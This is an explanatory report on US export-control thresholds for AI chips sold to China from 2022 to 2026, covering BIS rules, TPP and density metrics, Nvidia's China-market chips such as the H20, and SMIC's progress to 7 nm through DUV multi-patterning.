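# US export-control thresholds for AI chips and China's progress toward leading-edge chipmaking, 2022–2026

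## What the controls measure and how advanced chips are made

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence to ship the most capable artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, uses numerical limits to decide which chips need one. It has revised the limits several times, most recently in November 2026, and has changed the quantities it measures as well as the figures. It has also restricted sales of the machines, software and memory that Chinese firms would need to make comparable chips. China still makes its own AI chips, and analysts disagree widely about how fast it can improve them.

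### The government's reasons

BIS first justified the controls mainly on military grounds. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also raised a human-rights concern, that China was using AI to monitor and track citizens. It argued that "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, makes it hard for a supplier to know which goods will be put to military use. That difficulty is a reason to restrict the products themselves rather than sales to known military buyers. The same reasoning applies to chipmaking equipment because, as BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct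 Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explained, China can also obtain the chips by making them domestically.

By late 2026 the emphasis had moved towards AI models themselves. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) the worry is computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models, which the agency links to weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. (The text has "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

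The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the government restricts exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security. The Act gives the government considerable discretion. In a January 2026 rule, for example, BIS cited the security benefits of American leadership in AI as its reason for easing the review of some chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026).

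### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, stores what it has learned as billions of numbers called weights. Running the network mostly means multiplying tables of weights by tables of input numbers and adding up the products. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate operation. An AI accelerator is a processor with thousands of small circuits that perform these operations at the same time.

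Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, adapted them. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores. Each first-generation core multiplied two four-by-four tables of numbers and added a third, performing 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. Nvidia also moved to shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the circuits that multiply it are smaller and faster. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision well.

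An accelerator's usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and the speed of its links to other chips. The weights of a large model do not fit on the processor, so the chip must fetch them from separate memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, raises that rate. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread them over many chips, which must exchange partial results. The slower the links between chips, the longer they wait for those results.

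Training and inference depend on these properties to different degrees. Training sets a model's weights by running enormous quantities of text through the model, measuring the errors and adjusting every weight a little. Because it handles many examples together, the chip can fetch each weight once and reuse it many times, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The links between chips matter almost as much, since thousands of chips have to reconcile their adjustments at every step.

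Inference is the use of the finished model. The model can process all the words of a question together, and arithmetic speed is again the limit. But it generates the answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the chip must read the weights again for each token.

If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token, a chip must read 70 billion bytes from memory per token. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the usual point of comparison, reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. Its arithmetic circuits are fast enough for roughly 14,000. Operators narrow this gap by answering many users at once, so that one pass over the weights serves them all. But the chip must also re-read its record of each conversation, so memory becomes the limit again as conversations lengthen.

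Training and inference overlap. Developers now train models partly by having them write out long attempts at problems and rewarding the good ones, and this part of training uses the hardware much as inference does.

The gap between chips' arithmetic speed and their memory has been growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. A limit on arithmetic speed alone therefore restricts training more than inference.

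### Total processing performance

Arithmetic speed is nonetheless where BIS began, and its main measure is still total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 follows an industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the length in bits of the longest number being multiplied.

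The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. Including bit length in the formula prevents a maker from changing the score by quoting speed at another precision. Where precisions do give different results, BIS uses the highest. At 32 bits the H100's ordinary cores perform some 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,100, which has no legal effect because the 16-bit result is higher.

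Nvidia's brochure figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, double the number above. It assumes sparsity, meaning that two of every four weights are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS counts only the dense rate, which is the speed without this skipping.

The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The H100's TPP is 15,840, more than three times that. BIS also sets limits for whole data centres based on the combined TPP of their chips. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s. TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), put it at about 750.

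Anyone can calculate TPP from a chip's data sheet. But it is a theoretical peak that chips seldom sustain in real work, and it does not account for memory, links between chips or software. BIS has supplemented it with other measures, including performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area.

### Nodes, density and the firms involved

How much computing power fits on a chip depends mostly on manufacturing. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design AI accelerators but own no factories to make them. Huawei is the leading designer in China. Designers send their plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest and most advanced foundry, and SMIC is its nearest Chinese counterpart. A foundry coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, and etches and fills the result. It repeats this for dozens of layers,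 then cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work.

The machines that project the patterns come mainly from ASML, a Dutch company. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which can print much finer patterns in one exposure. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines and cannot sell them to China, so Chinese fabs print their finest lines with several DUV steps instead of one, a technique called multi-patterning.

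HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is trying to join them. A packager then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC itself does much of this packaging for Nvidia.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process, called a node, with a length such as "7 nm". The label once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, but it has not done so for decades. On TSMC's 7 nm process, the closest gates are more than 50 nm apart and the finest wires are 40 nm apart. Labels also do not compare well between companies. Intel's 10 nm process packed about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 91 million for TSMC's 7 nm process, and in 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its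 10 nm process "Intel 7".

American regulators have run into the same problem. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* classes a processor chip as "advanced-node" if its process is at 16/14 nm or below, and refers the reader to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap for what that means. A chip also qualifies, whatever its process is called, if it uses non-planar transistors, in which the current-carrying channel stands up from the surface of the silicon.

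Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better guide than the node name. Companies usually quote it for a standard mix of small circuits, weighted 60 per cent to a simple logic gate and 40 per cent to a more complex storage element, at the tightest spacing the process allows. Finished chips are less dense than this because they also contain on-chip memory, power wiring and external connections, which pack less tightly or hold no transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre.

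Density matters so much because chips can't grow much larger. A lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and the largest accelerators nearly fill it. From 2024 onwards, Nvidia responded by joining two dies into one processor, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. A firm with a less dense process can do the same and reach a given TPP with more silicon, but it needs more wafers, and more electricity because older transistors use more power for the same work. Most estimates of what Chinese firms can achieve depend on how much more of each they need.

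### How a control reaches a chip

BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology into ten categories with five groups in each. The code for AI chips is ECCN 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. Paragraphs a and b of the entry define the restricted chips, and paragraph c, which BIS added in December 2024, covers HBM. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips, so a firm cannot avoid the licence requirement by selling the chip inside a server.

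Whether a listed item needs an export licence depends on its destination, and BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the rules name Macau separately. Since October 2023, with a gap in 2025 and 2026, the chip controls have also applied to two wider groups, D:1 and D:4, with exceptions for close allies.

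The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it weighs the application on its merits. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved Nvidia's H200, a sibling of the H100 with more and faster memory, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. The rule kept the licence requirement. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal.

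TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and can ship them directly to Shanghai, so controls that covered only goods leaving American ports would have little effect. The foreign direct product rule closes this route by extending US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Under the BIS version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 limits falls under US law if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as chip-design programs, or if an essential machine in the factory is itself such a product. Every leading foundry uses American tools, so the rule covers practically all advanced chips.

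The 2024 text of the rule also had a destination test, which required someone in the transaction to know that the chip was bound for a controlled country or a company based in one. The rule also covered the manufacturing plans that a Chinese company sends to a foreign foundry. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule now applies worldwide, so the destination determines whether the chip needs a licence but no longer whether US law covers it.

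BIS restricts exports by buyer as well as by destination. Its Entity List names organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, that need licences for a far wider range of goods. For AI chips, BIS also considers where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Since November 2023, a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, has needed a licence if that parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

The status of that requirement was uncertain for a time, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains. In January 2025, BIS moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement was still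 in effect.

Chinese companies can face a stricter standard of review abroad than in China. Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Shenzhen could receive case-by-case review, while one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

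## October 2022 to early 2024: from link speed to chip density

In August 2022 the US government ordered Nvidia by letter to stop selling two accelerators to China without a licence: the A100, its leading data-centre chip since 2020, and the newer H100. A general rule followed on 7 October. In it BIS created entry 3A090 and gave it a test with two conditions. A chip fell under the entry only if it met both:

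- its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more; and
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up all its connections in both directions.

The first figure is almost the same as total processing performance (TPP), a term BIS adopted a year later. Variants of the limit covered unusual designs such as analogue processors, whose operations BIS treated as 8 bits long.

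BIS excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", a class that includes HBM, from the second condition, so a chip's memory bandwidth did not count toward the limit. The condition also applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" fast links. Nvidia therefore could not ship a fast chip with a software limit on its links that the customer might remove, and had to disable the links permanently.

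If a chip met both conditions, the seller needed a licence to export it to China, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Chips that missed either condition fell under a much weaker entry, 3A991.p, which starts at 8 TOPS and requires licences for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. The same rule restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that make processors at 16/14 nm or below (BIS, 2022).

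### How the A800 and H800 passed the test

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), 4 per cent above the processing limit. Its NVLink connections, Nvidia's dedicated links between accelerators, carry 600 GB/s, exactly the transfer limit, and its ordinary connection to the rest of the computer (PCIe) adds another 64 GB/s. The A100 was thus just over both limits, while the H100 was far over them, with a TPP of 15,840 and 900 GB/s of NVLink.

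Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to reduce only one number, and it chose link speed. In November 2022 it released the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with eight of its twelve NVLink connections working. The A800 had 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 64 GB/s of PCIe, for a total of 464 GB/s. The H800 followed in the spring of 2023 with the same NVLink bandwidth and 128 GB/s of PCIe, for a total of 528 GB/s.

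The A800 kept the A100's total processing performance of 4,992, and the H800 kept the H100's 15,840. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon in the A800 and H800 as basically identical to that in the originals. Nvidia did cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic performance, but 64-bit arithmetic is used for scientific simulation and hardly ever for neural networks.

The 2022 rule therefore did not limit the arithmetic speed of chips sold to China, as long as their links stayed under 600 GB/s. Nvidia could in principle have continued to sell each new generation there with links below that limit.

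### What the slower links cost

The links between chips slow a job down only when the chips have to wait for one another. A trained model running on a single accelerator sends almost nothing over them. If the model is too big for one chip and is split across the eight in a server, the chips pass intermediate results to each other, but these are tiny compared with the weights that each chip reads from its own memory. Memory usually limits such a job, and the A800 and H800 had the same memory as the A100 and H100 they were based on.

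Training puts more traffic on the links. If an H100 calculates for 100 milliseconds in each training step and then spends 10 exchanging results over NVLink, the step takes 110 milliseconds. On an H800 the exchange takes 22.5 milliseconds, which makes the step 11 per cent longer. With the same split, an A800 would take under 5 per cent longer than an A100. Programmers can recover some of this time by having the chips calculate and exchange simultaneously. The penalty grows with the traffic, so a job that spends a third of each step on exchanges on an H100 would take over 40 per cent longer on an H800.

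Large clusters already had another bottleneck in the network between servers. NVLink at that time connected only the eight accelerators inside one server. The network between servers typically gave each chip about 100 GB/s, a quarter of what even the H800's links could carry. Companies training on thousands of H800s used the same kind of network as companies with H100s.

The best-known example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. It reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised how its software divided the work among chips, which, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, made up for the slower links. The restriction made training harder, since the workaround took skilled engineering, but it fell well short of denying China the capability. BIS reached much the same view within a year, writing that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

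### The October 2023 limits

On 17 October 2023, BIS announced a replacement test, saying in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was dropping "interconnect bandwidth". In the rule itself, one exporter had asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, and BIS replied that it was keeping that condition in 3A090. But the 3A090 entry in the same document contains no such condition, so the reply probably dates from an earlier draft.

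BIS also simplified how it measured processing performance. The 2022 notes had counted 2N − 1 operations whenever a circuit combined N inputs into an output, and they had included operations that only manipulate bits. Exporters complained that "operation" had no consistent meaning in the industry. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts only multiply-accumulates. The result hardly changed for ordinary AI chips, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called the old and new measures extremely similar.

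The new entry had two tiers. Paragraph a covered a chip with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph b covered a chip with either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

The conditions overlap, and they are easier to follow as a grid. For a data-centre chip going to China, the outcomes were these:

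| TPP | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Free | Free | Notify | Licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Free | Notify | Notify | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

"Licence" meant a full application with a presumption of denial. "Notify" meant the seller could use a new exemption, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The seller told BIS about the sale, and BIS had 25 days to consult other agencies and decide whether the shipment could go ahead or needed a licence. BIS wanted the second tier because a buyer with enough money could still train a large model on such chips. BIS did not say how it would judge the notifications, and CSET listed the standard of review as unknown.

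### Why BIS added density

The new measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If an H100 were cut into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,960 and an area of about 204 square millimetres. Under a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone, a seller could send all four to China without a licence, and together they would do as much arithmetic as the original. But their density would still be the H100's 19.5, more than three times the 5.92 threshold in paragraph a.

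BIS could have caught the four quarters by lowering the TPP limit to 1,600. But according to CSET, that would also have restricted gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which the government did not want to control. For example, Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 spread over 815 square millimetres, a density of about 2.5. Newer designs and finer manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into the same area, so density is a rough proxy for how modern a chip is.

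At a performance density of 5.92, a die of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that chipmakers build, has a TPP of 4,800. The second condition in paragraph a therefore extends the main limit to smaller dies of the same density, down to about 270 square millimetres, below which their TPP is less than 1,600.

Because the measure divides by die area, a maker could lower a chip's score by adding useless area. The definition partly prevents this. The "applicable die area" includes only logic dies made on processes with non-planar transistors, which in practice means about 16 nm and below, so adding cheap, older silicon to the package does not lower the score. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official later clarified that the whole logic die counts, including its on-chip memory, but separate memory stacks do not. Sellers also cannot avoid the controls by mounting several small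 chips on one circuit board, because BIS adds up everything on the board. CSET notes that BIS already did this under the 2022 rule.

The limits left two gaps, both unattractive to use. If a company cut the H100's circuitry into ten parts instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,584, and a seller could export it freely at any density. The buyer would have to keep the ten parts on separate boards and connect them over a network, which would add a lot of assembly work, power use and waiting time. A maker could also sell a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 if it spread the circuits over more than 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly four dies the size of an H100's, but that would be an expensive way to get the performance of a 2020 chip.

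### Gaming chips and the RTX 4090

Gaming cards were a problem for any limit based on speed, because they use much the same circuits as accelerators and improve every couple of years. BIS dealt with this by also considering what a chip was for. A chip that was not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" stayed outside 3A090 if its TPP was under 4,800, whatever its density. At 4,800 or more, it fell under paragraph a, but the seller could use the 25-day notification instead of applying for a licence.

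According to CSET, which reviewed more than 100 chips, makers reveal a chip's purpose through its features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and through their data sheets and press releases.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card at the time, was the main product in the notification group. It performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. Its die measures 609 square millimetres, so its density is about 8.7. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and density would have faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia soon replaced the card in China with the RTX 4090 D, which has fewer working cores and a TPP of about 4,707. Its density of 7.7 would have put a data-centre chip in the top tier, but only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applied to gaming cards. The 11 per cent cut in TPP was therefore enough to avoid even the notification requirement.

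A buyer can physically fill a server with gaming cards, but the 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink. It therefore suits small models much better than training large ones, which is the use BIS was trying to prevent. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a proposal to build compliance checks into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) likewise think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They regard technical thresholds as always imperfect but still feasible.

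### The H20

Nvidia had a new set of data-centre chips for China ready within weeks of the October 2023 rule. The most important was the H20, which reached customers in 2024. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, but with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off.

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. Dividing 2,368 by 814 gives a density of 2.9. The chip then has to pass four tests:

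- Paragraph a, first condition: a TPP of 2,368 is under 4,800.
- Paragraph a, second condition: the TPP is over 1,600, but a density of 2.9 is under 5.92.
- Paragraph b, first condition: a density of 2.9 is inside the range, but a TPP of 2,368 is under 2,400.
- Paragraph b, second condition: the TPP is over 1,600, but a density of 2.9 is under 3.2.

It passed all four tests, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or notification. It passed the third by 32 points, or 1.3 per cent. The switched-off circuits helped because their silicon still counted as area, which lowered the density.

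Nvidia's two smaller chips for China passed for different reasons. The L20, with a TPP of 1,912 on a 609-square-millimetre die, has a density of 3.1, just under the 3.2 threshold. The L2 has a density of 5.2, which would have required a notification, but its TPP of 1,544 is below 1,600, where the density limits begin to apply. Together, the three chips fell just below three separate thresholds in the rule.

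The H20's other specifications look quite different from its arithmetic:

| Chip | TPP | Density | NVLink (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | To China under the 2022 rule | To China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence |
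| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 400 | 3,350 | Free | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | None | 1,008 | Free | Notify |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Free | Free |

Because BIS had dropped the link test, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's. Neither paragraph of the rule mentioned memory bandwidth, and the H20 had 4,000 GB/s, about a fifth more than the H100, which the rule kept out of China. The H20 was only slightly faster at arithmetic than the seven-year-old V100, but it could read its memory more than four times as fast.

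This mattered most for inference. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, an H20 can generate at most 57 tokens a second for one user, against the H100's 48. The H100 does better only when many people use the chip at once. In this simple calculation, the H20's total output stops rising at about 37 users, when its arithmetic circuits are fully busy. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users, and its output keeps rising until nearly 300. The calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which would favour the H20 further.

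The H20 was less suited to training. A company would need about 67,000 H20s to match the TPP of 10,000 H100s, and at the chips' rated power the H20s would use almost four times as much electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the H20 with Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, which had 23.6 times its TPP. If the 2022 limits had stayed in force, Chinese buyers could still have bought the H800, and the gap would have been 3.54 times. Per dollar, the B300 offered about five times as much TPP as the H20.

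### The April 2024 corrections

On 4 April 2024, BIS revised the 2023 rule without changing any of its numerical thresholds. BIS (2024) presented the changes as corrections and clarifications, though some had practical effects.

It extended the notification requirement to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they were buying. Before that, as CSET had pointed out, a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam could buy RTX 4090s without a licence. BIS created a separate exemption, Advanced Computing Authorized, for the remaining sales that needed no notice, such as those to other buyers in Vietnam. Anyone notifying BIS now had to submit the chip's TPP, its density and a document showing how the maker marketed it. BIS also made clear in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) that the notification requirement covered computers containing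 such chips as well as the chips.

Under two licence requirements for particular uses and activities, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for everything except data-centre chips in paragraph a. The agency described the other chips as less sensitive.

One correction reversed an accidental loosening of controls in the 2023 rule. The rule had moved computers containing a 3A090 chip into new subcategories, and BIS had applied only the new regional controls to these. As a result, some computers that had needed a licence for nearly every country now needed one for far fewer because they contained a restricted chip. BIS worried that exporters might insert a chip to reduce the licence requirements, so it restored the older controls.

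### Did the 2023 definition end legal workarounds?

Some accounts of the controls say, with good reason, that companies ran out of legal ways around the limits in October 2023 and evasion moved to smuggling. Nvidia had built the A800 and H800 around a single weak condition, the limit on link speed. Once BIS removed it, a designer could no longer keep a training chip's computing performance and give up something less valuable. To sell freely in China, Nvidia had to accept a TPP of about 15 per cent of the H100's. The limits also leave an honest seller little room for doubt, since anyone with a data sheet and a die measurement can work out whether a data-centre chip is restricted. A buyer in China who wanted an H100 then had to find someone willing to break the law, and US prosecutors have since charged several people with smuggling such chips.

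Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the rule's limits, sold it openly in large numbers, and gave it better memory than the chip it replaced. For companies that mainly needed to run models, it was a legal substitute for the H100 and was better for some jobs.

Whether the H20 was a workaround depends on what the limits were for. The heading of BIS's explanation of the new thresholds gave the aim as controlling chips for AI training. By that standard, the rule allowed the H20 on purpose, or at least the chip was weak in the way BIS intended. The H20 did not defeat the purpose of the 2023 rule in the way the A800 had defeated that of the 2022 rule. But that purpose was narrow. During 2024, inference became a larger share of AI computing, and developers began to use it heavily within training, so a chip that was weak at training and strong at inference became more valuable without any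 change to its specifications. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, this time on the basis of its memory and links.

The timing also weakens the claim about smuggling. China had been unable to buy A100s and H100s legally since 2022, so people had a reason to smuggle them before the definition changed. BIS was already citing diversion through third countries in October 2023. Its rule that month extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, although BIS presumed approval there unless the buyer had its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country. The new limits probably increased demand for smuggled chips by taking away the H800, but that demand already existed.

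Besides smuggling, a Chinese company could still use chips it had stockpiled or rent restricted chips from a cloud provider abroad, which CSET expected to be one of the next issues for BIS. It could also try to have a foreign foundry make its own designs. CSET notes that foundries lack the technology to calculate TPP or density from a customer's design files and depend largely on what the customer tells them. BIS gave them an easier test, requiring them to investigate before making any design that would end up in a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A customer could still get past this test by lying about the finished product.

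## 2020 to 2024: how China reached 7 nm without EUV machines

SMIC was the only serious domestic alternative for Chinese chip designers that could not use a foreign foundry. By July 2021 it was making 7 nm-class chips, which TSMC had brought into mass production by 2018. SMIC had only DUV machines and relied on multi-patterning, as TSMC had for its first 7 nm process, which also did not use EUV.

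### The limit of a single exposure

Engineers measure the fineness of a pattern by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a lens focuses the image on the wafer. The lines on the mask split the light into beams, which spread at wider angles as the pitch shrinks. The lens must capture at least two beams to form an image of the lines. If the pitch is too small, the second beam misses the lens and the wafer receives even light with no pattern.

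The smallest pitch a lens can print is therefore the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, which measures the widest angle of light the lens accepts. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners, use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their smallest pitch is 193 / (2 × 1.35), or 71.5 nm.

Factories can't quite reach this figure. Lithographers write the limit as

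half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where k1 measures how hard the process is pushing the optics and cannot go below 0.25. An anonymous lithographer, Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023), put the practical minimum at 0.27, for a half-pitch of 38 nm and a pitch of about 76 nm. The industry's own roadmap, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), placed the limit at a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. TSMC's 7 nm process needs wires 40 nm apart. Its fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor, are about 33 nm apart.

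### Two lines from one, then four

The fab can instead split the lines between two masks. It prints every other line at a pitch of 80 nm, etches them, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. But if the second set lands 3 nm off target, each line is 3 nm too close to one neighbour and 3 nm too far from the other. Four masks allow an even finer pattern. *Layout Decomposition for Quadruple Patterning Lithography and Beyond* (2014) covers how chip-design software assigns each shape to a mask, and shows layouts that are possible with four masks but not with three.

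Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second printing of lines:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, each 20 nm wide and with a pitch of 80 nm.
2. It coats everything with a film 20 nm thick.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain where each mandrel stood, and all the walls are now 40 nm apart.
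5. It uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

The thickness of the film sets the position of the new lines, so there is no second exposure that could be misaligned. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab uses the first spacers as mandrels and repeats the coating and etching, which halves the pitch again. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019) describes test wafers made this way, with lines that started 128 nm apart and ended 32 nm apart. Halving the 76 nm limit twice would give 19 nm.

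The method can introduce its own error, called pitch walking. If the mandrels in the example come out 22 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps between spacers alternate between 22 and 18 nm. In quadruple patterning, an error in the width of the first lines carries through both halvings of the pitch.

Spacers also produce only long parallel lines, which the fab must cut into segments. The cuts take further exposures, and these do have to line up with what is already on the wafer, because a misplaced cut can damage the neighbouring wire. SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, describes a variant that tolerates more misalignment but needs two cut masks instead of one.

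### What the extra steps cost

Graphien counts three or four scanner passes for each of a few critical layers at 7 nm, the most that anyone had attempted with immersion machines. Each pass needs its own mask and scanner time, so printing a layer in four passes takes four times the scanner capacity of printing it in one.

Overlay, the accuracy with which one pattern lands on another, is the hardest part. Fabs normally send a wafer to whichever of several matched machines is free. According to Graphien, this nearly doubles the overlay error compared with using one machine throughout. To reduce the error, a fab can keep its critical wafers on one machine, measure more points on each wafer, or strip off a badly placed pattern and print it again. These measures all slow production. If a fab reprints 30 per cent of its wafers, it needs 30 per cent more scanners. A fab with enough money and machines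 can therefore partly make up for less accurate equipment.

The losses from each extra pass also compound. If each of ten extra passes ruined 2 per cent of the chips, only 82 per cent would survive, even if every other step were perfect. EUV removes many of these passes.

### Huawei loses TSMC, and SMIC keeps its suppliers

In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the listing did not stop foreign foundries from working for it. As CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts, Huawei replaced American chips with its own designs and had foundries abroad make them on American equipment. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and its account, from 2023, relies heavily on unnamed industry sources.)

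In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, and stockpiled them until August, when the department extended the rule to any chip made with American technology and sold to Huawei. TSMC stopped making Huawei's 7 nm phone chips that September, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 per cent in 2021. At the start of 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019.

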